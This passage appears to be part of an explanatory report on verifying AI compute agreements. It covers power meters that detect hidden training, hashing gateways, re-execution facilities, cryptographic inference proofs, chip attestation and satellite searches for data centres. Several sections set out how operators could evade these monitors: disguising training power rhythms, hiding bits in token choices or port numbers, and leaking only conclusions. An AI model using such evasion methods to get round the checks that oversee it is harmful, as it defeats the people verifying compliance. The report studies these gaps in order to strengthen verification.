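The approach also depends on a complete and honest reference recording, and Kimpson shows that a bad one can cause two very different failures. If some permitted work were missing from both sets of recordings, the verifier would soon notice the failure and could record the missing work. When idle time was missing, for example, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

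The monitor can also fail without warning. When idle time was missing from the first set of recordings but present in the second, the program treated the idle readings as very unusual. Because those readings were supposed to be acceptable, the alarm threshold rose to accommodate them, and hidden training then fell below it. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training but raised no alarms on permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

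Detection also fails without warning if the reference recordings include training. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, just as they would have to verify that a reference warhead is genuine. They would also need recordings from several sessions, because a reference made from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

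The verifier can check whether a monitor has silently failed by running some known training. A working monitor flagged all of this training, while the blinded monitor flagged only 0.17%. But the check did not expose the reference that contained 5% training, because the monitor using it still flagged more than 99% of openly run training and missed only the hidden run. The test runs therefore have to closely resemble permitted work.

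An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor also almost always reacted to non-AI work, and it reacted to training steps that computed changes to the weights and then discarded them. Detecting undeclared work could be enough for an agreement that requires operators to declare every job. But a company that serves many models to many customers would have a much longer list to declare, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works as the list grows.

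### One meter for a whole building

Putting one meter on the cable that feeds a building would be much easier than putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in simulation because they had no recordings from a real site. They simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model and inference with one they built themselves. In each simulated data centre, one large job took 90% of the peak AI power and several small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to determine whether the large job was training or inference.

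The rhythm of a training run drifts when chips overheat or network links become congested. A test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of runs without drift but only 59% of those with slight drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each rhythm is in each piece. It then looks for a strong rhythm that changes only gradually from one piece to the next.

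The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. At this setting, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a great deal. A fairly simple meter was enough, as long as it took two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

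Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at a total of 46 settings. The method still caught at least 95% of five-minute recordings at 43 of them. The most effective setting hid 55% of recordings, and a variant they tested separately hid 73%. Neither slowed the chips, but both made training less effective. In small-scale training, the first disguise needed 267% more compute to reach the same result, and the variant needed 93% more.

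With those penalties, the 26-day run in the earlier example would take about 50 or 95 days. The penalty might be lower in practice, since it fell from 93% to 81% when the researchers tuned the training settings to suit the disguise. They measured the penalty on a model with 30 million parameters, more than 10,000 times smaller than the one in the example, and nobody knows whether it would be similar for a frontier developer.

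### From single alarms to a decision

A 1% false-alarm rate sounds low, but there are 288 five-minute windows in a day. One meter at an honest site would therefore raise about three false alarms a day:

*288 × 0.01 = 2.88*

If the windows were independent, the site would have no false alarms on only about 6% of days. A thousand such meters would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms a day. The problem is worse for single-chip detectors. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per half-minute, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would raise about 88 false alarms a day on one chip. The verifier could reduce that number by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more training.

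The verifier therefore has to pool a day's data before it acts, most simply by counting alarms. An honest site that averages three alarms a day would have ten or more on fewer than one day in a thousand, so the verifier could investigate when the daily count reaches ten. A training run that triggered the detector in 27% of windows would produce about 78 alarms a day, well above this threshold.

Kimpson and colleagues mainly used a running total, which allows the verifier to stop at any time. For each new window, *p* is the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. The total starts at 1, and the verifier multiplies it by:

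*1 / (2√p)*

If only 1% of honest windows look as suspicious, *p* is 0.01 and the total grows fivefold. A typical window has a *p* of 0.5, which shrinks the total by 29%. The verifier raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. An honest site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering one, provided its windows are independent. Three of 2,000 simulated honest days (0.15%) produced false alarms, which is consistent with that limit.

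Against the disguise that hid most windows, this test caught 44% of simulated training runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The disguise works better for some runs than for others, and a run that is hard to detect early in the day usually stays hard to detect. If each window were instead an independent chance of detection, a day would have been enough to catch practically all of the runs. For 25 of the 200 runs, the total did not grow on average, so longer observation would not have helped. Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the other strong disguise.

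Pooling reduces false alarms, but a fresh test every day at 1,000 sites would still raise about one a day, as in the earlier example of automatic challenge inspections. It would be more practical to respond to an alarm first by requesting records or rerunning the declared work.

### How much computing a power meter could miss

Compute accounting requires knowing how much computing took place, and recognising training does not show this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the most hidden work a chip could do while its total energy use remained consistent with the declared work. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran.

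The calculation is difficult because a computer operation has no fixed energy cost. On A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this variation came from the number format. Even in a single 16-bit format the cost ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced. If the declared work used less energy than the maximum, the difference could have powered something else:

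*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (highest cost − lowest cost) + uncertainty in idle energy) / cost per hidden operation*

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The hidden operation that used the least energy in the experiments took about 0.51 picojoules, so the uncertainty about the declared work leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 90% of capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 26%. The total of 116% can exceed full capacity because the hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

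This ceiling is deliberately pessimistic. The operations that used the least energy multiplied zeros, which would train nothing, and perhaps no real job could combine all the worst cases. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran real jobs that hid work equal to 41% of capacity, about as much as a cluster at 40% utilisation does in total, without making the energy total look suspicious.

More information would lower the ceiling. The last column of the table applies the single-chip results to the example cluster of 100,000 H100s. This is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their figures hold for other chips or whole clusters.

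| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity | Time to hide 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% | 10 days |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 34% | 34 days |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two sample language-model workloads | 7.1% | 5 months |
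| Also that the chip was in active use throughout | 5.9% | 6 months |

Each row adds a condition that may be hard to meet. No available method lets an outside verifier determine a chip's clock speed, and if the clock speed is unknown, re-execution would leave the ceiling at around 100%. The last two rows also depend on assumptions about the hidden job, which the verifier cannot inspect. Even at 5.9%, the operator of the example cluster could hide 10^24 FLOP in about two days, so power readings alone would not be enough to enforce the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit. They would be more useful under a notice agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, combined with re-execution and perhaps an antenna that detects the clock speed from a chip's radio emissions.

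### From the laboratory to a working data centre

Because power monitoring puts only a weak limit on the quantity of training, the simulated building meter works best at a site whose operator has promised to do no training. If an agreement permits training below a threshold, the meter will also detect the permitted runs, and it cannot reliably establish their size. The smallest hidden run that Kimpson and colleagues tested used 20% of the site's AI power. The method still detected it, but in the earlier example 7% of a cluster's yearly output was enough for a secret run.

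Workloads other than training can produce a similar periodic signal, including servers reading prompts under steady load, large batches of model evaluations and non-AI programs that run in a loop. On a single A100, the chip's power management produced a rhythm in the range that the detector searches. The verifier could keep a list of such signals for each site, but compiling it would require access to the equipment. Training could also go undetected without any intent to hide it. Grid operators want data centres to smooth out their power swings, and equipment installed for that purpose could flatten the training rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier would then have to measure between that equipment and the chips.

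The evidence also comes from a narrow range of hardware. Both studies with an outside probe used one Nvidia H200, hosted by the same company. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips together, all made by Nvidia. None of the studies tested chips from Google, AMD or Huawei, though an agreement that included China would have to cover Huawei's chips. The studies also didn't report any tests on reinforcement learning, which may look like inference because much of it consists of generating trial answers.

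The researchers form a small, overlapping group. Kimpson is an author of two of the four studies and of the paper on energy limits. Baker and Kulp both worked on the six-layer design that proposed these sensors, and Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would need such sensors. The researchers report many weaknesses in their own methods and have released recordings or code that others can examine, but nobody without a stake in the approach has yet tried to defeat these detectors.

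The most useful next experiment would put an outside meter on a real cluster while its operator ran known jobs, some of them disguised. Kimpson and colleagues plan a study of this kind but lack the hardware. Companies already hold much of the necessary data. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that real-world measurements of power swings from AI workloads are lacking, and Ko and Zhu could not test their model quantitatively because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary.

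Meta's *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company manages power at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The meters in the racks consistently overstate consumption, so engineers correct the readings using sensors on the panels that feed several racks. Power lines within the site carry uneven loads even when similar racks run the same steady job, because the lines feed different mixes of equipment. In summer, cooling sometimes takes more power than planned. A verifier who set alarm thresholds from a simulation or a single chip would have to adjust them for all these effects.

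## Experiments that check the content of a computation

Power readings can indicate that a cluster is training a model, but they cannot identify the model or the data. To identify these, a verifier has to examine the computation itself, which contains the secrets the operator most wants to keep. Researchers have proposed four ways to do this without revealing them. The verifier could rerun a sample of the work in a guarded facility, fingerprint everything that leaves the data centre, require a mathematical proof of the result, or rely on a signed report from the chip.

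### Fingerprints that bind the operator

Most of these methods start with a hash, a short number calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file or construct a second file that matches it. An operator can therefore give the verifier hashes of its training data, code and saved weights without revealing any of them. If the verifier later asks to check one of these files, the operator cannot swap in another.

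Very short messages are an exception, because a verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest hashing at least ten tokens together.

A matching hash shows only that the operator has not changed the record since making it. Checking whether the record describes a real computation requires running part of that computation again. Shavit's scheme would rerun parts of a training run, starting each from one saved copy of the weights and checking that it leads to the next. For inference, a trusted facility gives the recorded prompt to the declared model and compares its answer with the recorded one. Re-execution adds little to the total computing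 power used because a modest random sample is enough, as the earlier sampling arithmetic showed.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the same chip may change the order when it handles more requests at once. This changes the results only slightly, but it can change which token a model picks when two have almost the same score, and the rest of the answer then builds on that different token. In models that use only some of their parameters on each token, these small differences can also send a token to a different part of the network, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary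 of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers.

Comparing hashes of two such answers doesn't help, because even the slightest difference changes the hash completely. Some researchers therefore compare the numbers inside the model and accept small differences. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, compresses some of these numbers into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store them in full. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms, even when the two machines used different types of chip. A newer method, DiFR, can make both machines use the same random choices. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that DiFR distinguished a model from a copy with 4-bit weights almost perfectly.

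These tests mostly imitate a company that secretly serves a cheaper model. A state might look for ways to cheat that stay within the tolerance. For example, it could leak data by choosing tokens in a way that looks like rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues use measurements by Rinberg and others to estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is over 200 times less than without checks. In the worst case, 200,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second:

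*200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second*

At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take under three days. The 500-billion-parameter model in the first section's example would be about that size if stored as 16-bit numbers.

Making the computation exactly repeatable would close this gap. Verde, another 2025 system, fixes the order of the additions so that several types of Nvidia chip give identical results, but Song reports that this slows inference by 58–98%. It is easier to repeat a job on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same batch of requests. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the company Thinking Machines Lab that many fast inference programs already give identical results under those conditions. They also cite the software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its V4 model in April 2026, which gives the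 same result whatever else is in the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verifier would still need a detailed log of how the operator ran each job, and either matching chips or software that imitates them exactly.

All these measurements come from inference. Training is probably harder to repeat, because each update starts from the last one and small differences can build up. Starting each check from saved weights limits the build-up but requires the operator to store more copies of them. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training runs as a direction for future research, although agreements on large training runs would need it most.

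### A facility for rerunning secret work

Rerunning a job takes the secret weights and data, so it would have to happen in a guarded room like the one described earlier. The most detailed plan for such a room comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It works as follows:

1. Devices on the network cables hash the data entering and leaving a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
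2. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends them down a one-way cable into an isolated facility on the operator's site.
3. The operator brings in the matching data and the details needed to repeat the job.
4. Two sets of computers, one belonging to each side, check the data against the hashes, rerun the job and look for breaches of the rules.
5. If both reach the same verdict, the facility releases it. Both sides can see exactly what leaves.

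The design requires the two sides to inspect only simple optical parts together, such as a splitter that copies the light in one fibre into two. They do not need a processor that both trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The draft separates three kinds of failure. If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility until someone has investigated. The verifier could still use its computer to cause a disagreement that leaks one bit of secret information, so the two sides have to agree on how many disagreements they will tolerate.

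Telling malfunctions from breaches could take a lot of work. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so if a harmless fault affected one job in a million, investigators would have at least one unexplained mismatch every day. The draft leaves open how to resolve these mismatches, because that is partly a political question.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the hardware it monitors. He thinks engineers could build it from parts already on sale. The draft was written to attract criticism, which Cankaya expects experts to give on paper before the design is ready for a laboratory. Some pieces are further along. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that reruns inference despite the rounding problem.

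### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

Re-execution can only check work that appears in the records, so the records have to be complete. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway to capture all the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive only hashes of this data, but could later demand the data behind any hash. If an operator secretly trained a model and sent it out of the data centre, the gateway would record a hash that the operator could not explain.

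Even when traffic is hashed, a sender can hide information in details that nobody checks. For example, each internet message carries a port number that its sender can choose fairly freely. Choosing 5000 or 5001 to mean "no" or "yes" sends one bit, so 1,000 messages a second would send about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway therefore replaces these numbers with random ones. Each side contributes to the random numbers and commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the outcome. The gateway also holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes signals hidden in their timing. Splitters let each side watch the other's devices for tampering.

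Storing the traffic looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that together generate 200 million tokens a second and send each token in its own wasteful 200-byte message. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) a year. That would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient storage could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, with parts costing less than salaries.

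These are estimates for a device that nobody has yet tested. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the 100,000-chip cluster would send out about 320,000. The researchers note that banks and stock exchanges already use network taps at high speeds, and that other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100,000 megabits a second. Those precedents make the speed believable, but they are weaker evidence that the assembled gateway would withstand a hostile government.

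The gateway also has gaps by design. It does not limit what an operator can smuggle into the data centre, and it works only if the data centre has no other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio. Above all, it does not stop the operator from secretly training a forbidden model, using it on site to answer a valuable question, and sending out only the conclusion. Even by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off, the operator could send out about a kilobit a day. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 20 million years, but a kilobit is enough to send a conclusion in a short sentence.

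### Proving an answer mathematically

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for a shared facility. The operator commits to a model's weights. When the model answers a prompt, a program turns the calculation into a huge set of equations and commits to a solution. It then shows that the solution holds at random points it could not have predicted. A false solution would fail at almost every such point. The proof is short compared with the computation, and if it is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing about the weights.

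On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The main purpose is to let customers confirm which model answered them, but Anthropic says such proofs could also help to verify rules on the pace of AI development. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main results:

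| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof on ordinary processors | 17–21 seconds |
| Computing cost per chip, compared with normal use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

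Earlier systems were far slower for the size of their models. Song lists one that took about an hour to prove a run of an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and another that took 803 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model. FlashProve may not be the system that supports the largest model, since *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework that could support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. Proofs do not need unusual hardware. *Sable* (2026), another proof system for language models, proved a sequence of 16,384 tokens on one GPU, using 174 gibibytes of ordinary memory and at most 72 gibibytes of GPU memory.

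Proving every answer would still be impractical. Because proving an answer takes 72 times as much computation as producing it, a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers would need 7.2 million more to prove all its work, over a third of the world's frontier AI chips. A verifier would need far less computation because it can check a random sample, as it does with re-execution. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. By the earlier arithmetic, a sample of that size would probably expose an operator that misreported one answer in a thousand.

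The mismatch in arithmetic is a more serious obstacle. Song explains that FlashProve proves the computation of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas companies serve their models with decimal numbers and round as they go. The two versions can diverge in long answers or when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and an honest company then cannot prove the answer it gave. An agreement could require operators to run the whole-number version, but they would have to change how they serve their models.

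Song, an independent researcher, has tried to prove the ordinary calculation instead, accepting only the rounding errors expected from the hardware. In one test, the system accepted an honest answer and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including skipped layers and weights cut to 4 bits. However, the complete proofs used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and each took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. The default settings also let an operator skip almost half the computation without failing the check. Tightening that limit to 10% would make proofs require about 6.6 times the computing resources. Nobody else appears to have confirmed Song's results.

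A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that checks it. The FlashProve team wrote one checking program in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. According to Help Net Security, the team still cannot promise that its paper, its formal mathematics and its running code all describe the same system. The code is public, so outsiders can look for discrepancies. Commercial products may give outsiders less to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that the launch announcement for a system called Attestable neither named the proof method nor included an analysis of its security.

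FlashProve covers only inference. Proofs of training are further away, though Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that researchers could extend the method to frontier training runs. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

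### Chips that report on themselves

The quickest way to learn what a chip is running is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of its software. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with its key. The verifier compares the hash with a list of approved programs and uses the manufacturer's records to confirm that the signature came from a real chip. If an approved program then hashes the model's weights, the signed report can also identify the model.

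Some processors and AI chips already have this feature, usually as part of "confidential computing", which encrypts data so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Song cites tests on an H100 in which it reduced the chip's output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. That is a tiny overhead compared with FlashProve's. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that current versions are usually unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. Current versions also give little protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, so the machines would need tamper-resistant enclosures.

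Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are still at the design stage, would place a small security processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor would monitor the chip's activity and block work that breaks the rules. The rules would be software, so the parties could change them without replacing the chips. For example, the processor could enforce the limits on connections between chips that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

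Both approaches require trust in the chip's maker, who may be working for the government under inspection. A Chinese manufacturer would hold the keys to its own chips and could sign false reports about a Chinese data centre. If the data centre used American chips, China would worry that their security features contained a secret way to spy on it or switch it off. Inspecting the chips would not settle the matter, because no single technique can rule out sabotage by a highly capable state during design or manufacture, according to a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others that Cankaya and colleagues cite. Some alterations are nearly invisible even under an electron microscope.

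Attestation is therefore much more useful between parties that already trust the manufacturer. For example, an American regulator could use it to check an American cloud company, or a laboratory could use it to guard against its own staff.

### What the methods offer an inspector

| Method | What success would establish | What the verifier learns | Cost | Works with existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
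| Re-execution | Sampled jobs give the recorded results | A short verdict | The sampled work again, plus a guarded facility | Yes | Researchers have tested it for inference; the shared facility is a plan |
| Network gateway | The operator can account for the data that left | Hashes | Storage under 1% of the data centre's cost (estimate) | Yes | Design and partial simulation |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model gives this answer | The proof and the model's general structure | 72–94 times normal use for each answer | Yes, with whole-number arithmetic | Prototype for inference |
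| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded approved software | A signed report | 3–15% of output in one set of tests | Only if they have the feature | On sale, but unsuitable between rivals |

The methods work better together. The gateway would capture the evidence, and re-execution would check a sample of it. Cankaya would replace the rerun facility with cryptographic proofs if they became practical, because the operator could then keep its data in-house. Attestation could add an easy first check that a rival state would have to defeat, but it should not be the only check.

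None of the four directly shows that a chip did nothing else. Song says this explicitly about cryptographic proofs, which show that the operator has a record of a valid calculation but not which chip did it. An operator might produce the proof on one machine while another did something forbidden. The verifier therefore still has to use compute accounting to check whether the confirmed work would have kept the declared chips busy.

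Even confirmed work may take less computing than it seems to. Song cites a 2026 paper on "hollow" models, which look large but contain so many zeros or simple patterns that a computer can run them with less computation than their size suggests. A proof that the answers came from the committed weights would still be valid. But if the verifier credited the operator with all the computation a large model normally needs, the operator would have spare chip time that the verifier thought was in use.

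At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker, the six-layer design's lead author, outlined how checking the chips' memory might help. The verifier would ask for randomly chosen pieces of data that should be in a chip's memory, and the operator would have to answer quickly. If the declared model and other known data fill the memory, there is little room for a secret model. Cankaya's draft includes such tests as an optional second source of evidence but relies mainly on the taps.

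### A genuine model can still be dangerous

Proof of which model ran is most useful after someone has tested that model, because it would expose an operator who switched models after the test. It would not show whether the tests were good enough. If the evaluators missed a dangerous ability, every later proof could correctly show that the operator was running the tested model, but the model would still be dangerous.

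An approved model can also be run for a banned purpose, such as fraud or a secret influence campaign. Cankaya considers this the hardest breach to detect. The weights, software and chip would all pass inspection, and only the prompts and answers would reveal the problem. A person or another AI system would have to read a sample of them inside the guarded facility. If an AI system did the reading, a cryptographic proof could show that it gave a particular verdict, but not that the verdict was right.

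## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

The checks on a computation's power use and content work only at sites the verifier knows about. To find other sites, the verifier has to look for suspicious buildings and track chips. Researchers outside government already try to do both with public information.

### A public catalogue

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of 96 large AI data centres. Together, their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. For comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most electrical power for computing, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most computing power, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, or eleven times the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples.

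The search usually starts with a written source, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the catalogue lists company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Analysts knew only the county, so they searched satellite images until they found freshly cleared land, then buildings that matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in a business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

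In satellite images, analysts can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its large cooling fans, row of backup generators and electrical substation. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are sharp enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Permits add details that images cannot show. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists how many generators the site has and how powerful they are. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Many local governments put these permits online. A verifier could not expect a secretive state to publish them, so the catalogue's success in the United States is weak evidence of how well the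 method would work in China.

Satellite images also provide a check on what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and the Colossus site in Memphis with the public record. It found inconsistencies and concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone.

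### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw:

*computing power in megawatts = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. In other cases where Epoch AI had a reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. The analysts had adjusted the model using those same cases, so this range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

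Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because the analysts had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and the model does not cover them.

Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers and other equipment. They rarely know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They then convert the total to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents from four types of Google chip. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". An inspector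 can therefore use this method to estimate how large a site is, but not to determine what it computes or for whom.

### Chips without a known address

Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identified the owners of 15.7 million. These numbers seem to be H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's supply, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. It also says that Chinese companies hold just over 5%, which is consistent with the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China.

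The share of the world's AI computing capacity with a known location has since risen a lot. Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the total by 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

That remainder may include very few hidden chips. The catalogue prioritises large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and is still expanding beyond the United States. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. If some of Google's chips are in a building missing from the catalogue, Google still knows where they are and could declare them. The search for hidden chips would begin only after operators had declared theirs.

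The ownership figures are also less exact than the word "traced" suggests, because nobody tracked the chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses revenue, prices and occasional disclosures to estimate how many chips each manufacturer sold, and most of its confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership then divides Nvidia's sales among its customers, using Nvidia's statement that its largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue and financial analysts' estimates of each one's share. About a quarter of the computing power Nvidia has sold still has no named owner, and smaller cloud companies may own most of it.

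Even a perfect list of chip owners would not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page notes that companies often build data centres outside their home country and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Chips also spend weeks or months in transit or waiting to be installed.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could identify most of the missing owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But they get this figure by subtracting one uncertain number from another. If the estimate of total production were 5% too low, another million chips would be unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. For a better estimate, a verifier would need the manufacturers' records, which an agreement could require them to provide.

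### How small a site satellites can find

The 10-megawatt detection limit mentioned earlier comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

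Cooling needs are a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. The chips in a 10-megawatt site fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large chillers, which are rare on buildings that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, so its cooling equipment does not distinguish it from those buildings.

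Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But searching a whole country for data centres is harder than recognising one in an image. A classifier that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would give analysts a thousand false leads if it scanned a million buildings.

At 40% utilisation, the roughly 10,000 H100s in a 10-megawatt site supply:

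*10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day*

The site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and 10^26 in the ten months given earlier. Newer equipment is faster. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 10 megawatts of similar hardware would match 11,750 H100s. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. With both changes and the same 40% utilisation, the site would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. These changes wouldn't make a 10-megawatt building harder for satellites to find, but they would let an operator do more computation in it.

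All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state were trying, Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain.

The verifier has more time to find a new data centre than to catch a training run. Construction takes months or years, and Sentinel-2 satellite images can show the cleared land long before the chips arrive. A satellite search could give early warning even of a run that takes only weeks.

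### Electricity, trade, money and people

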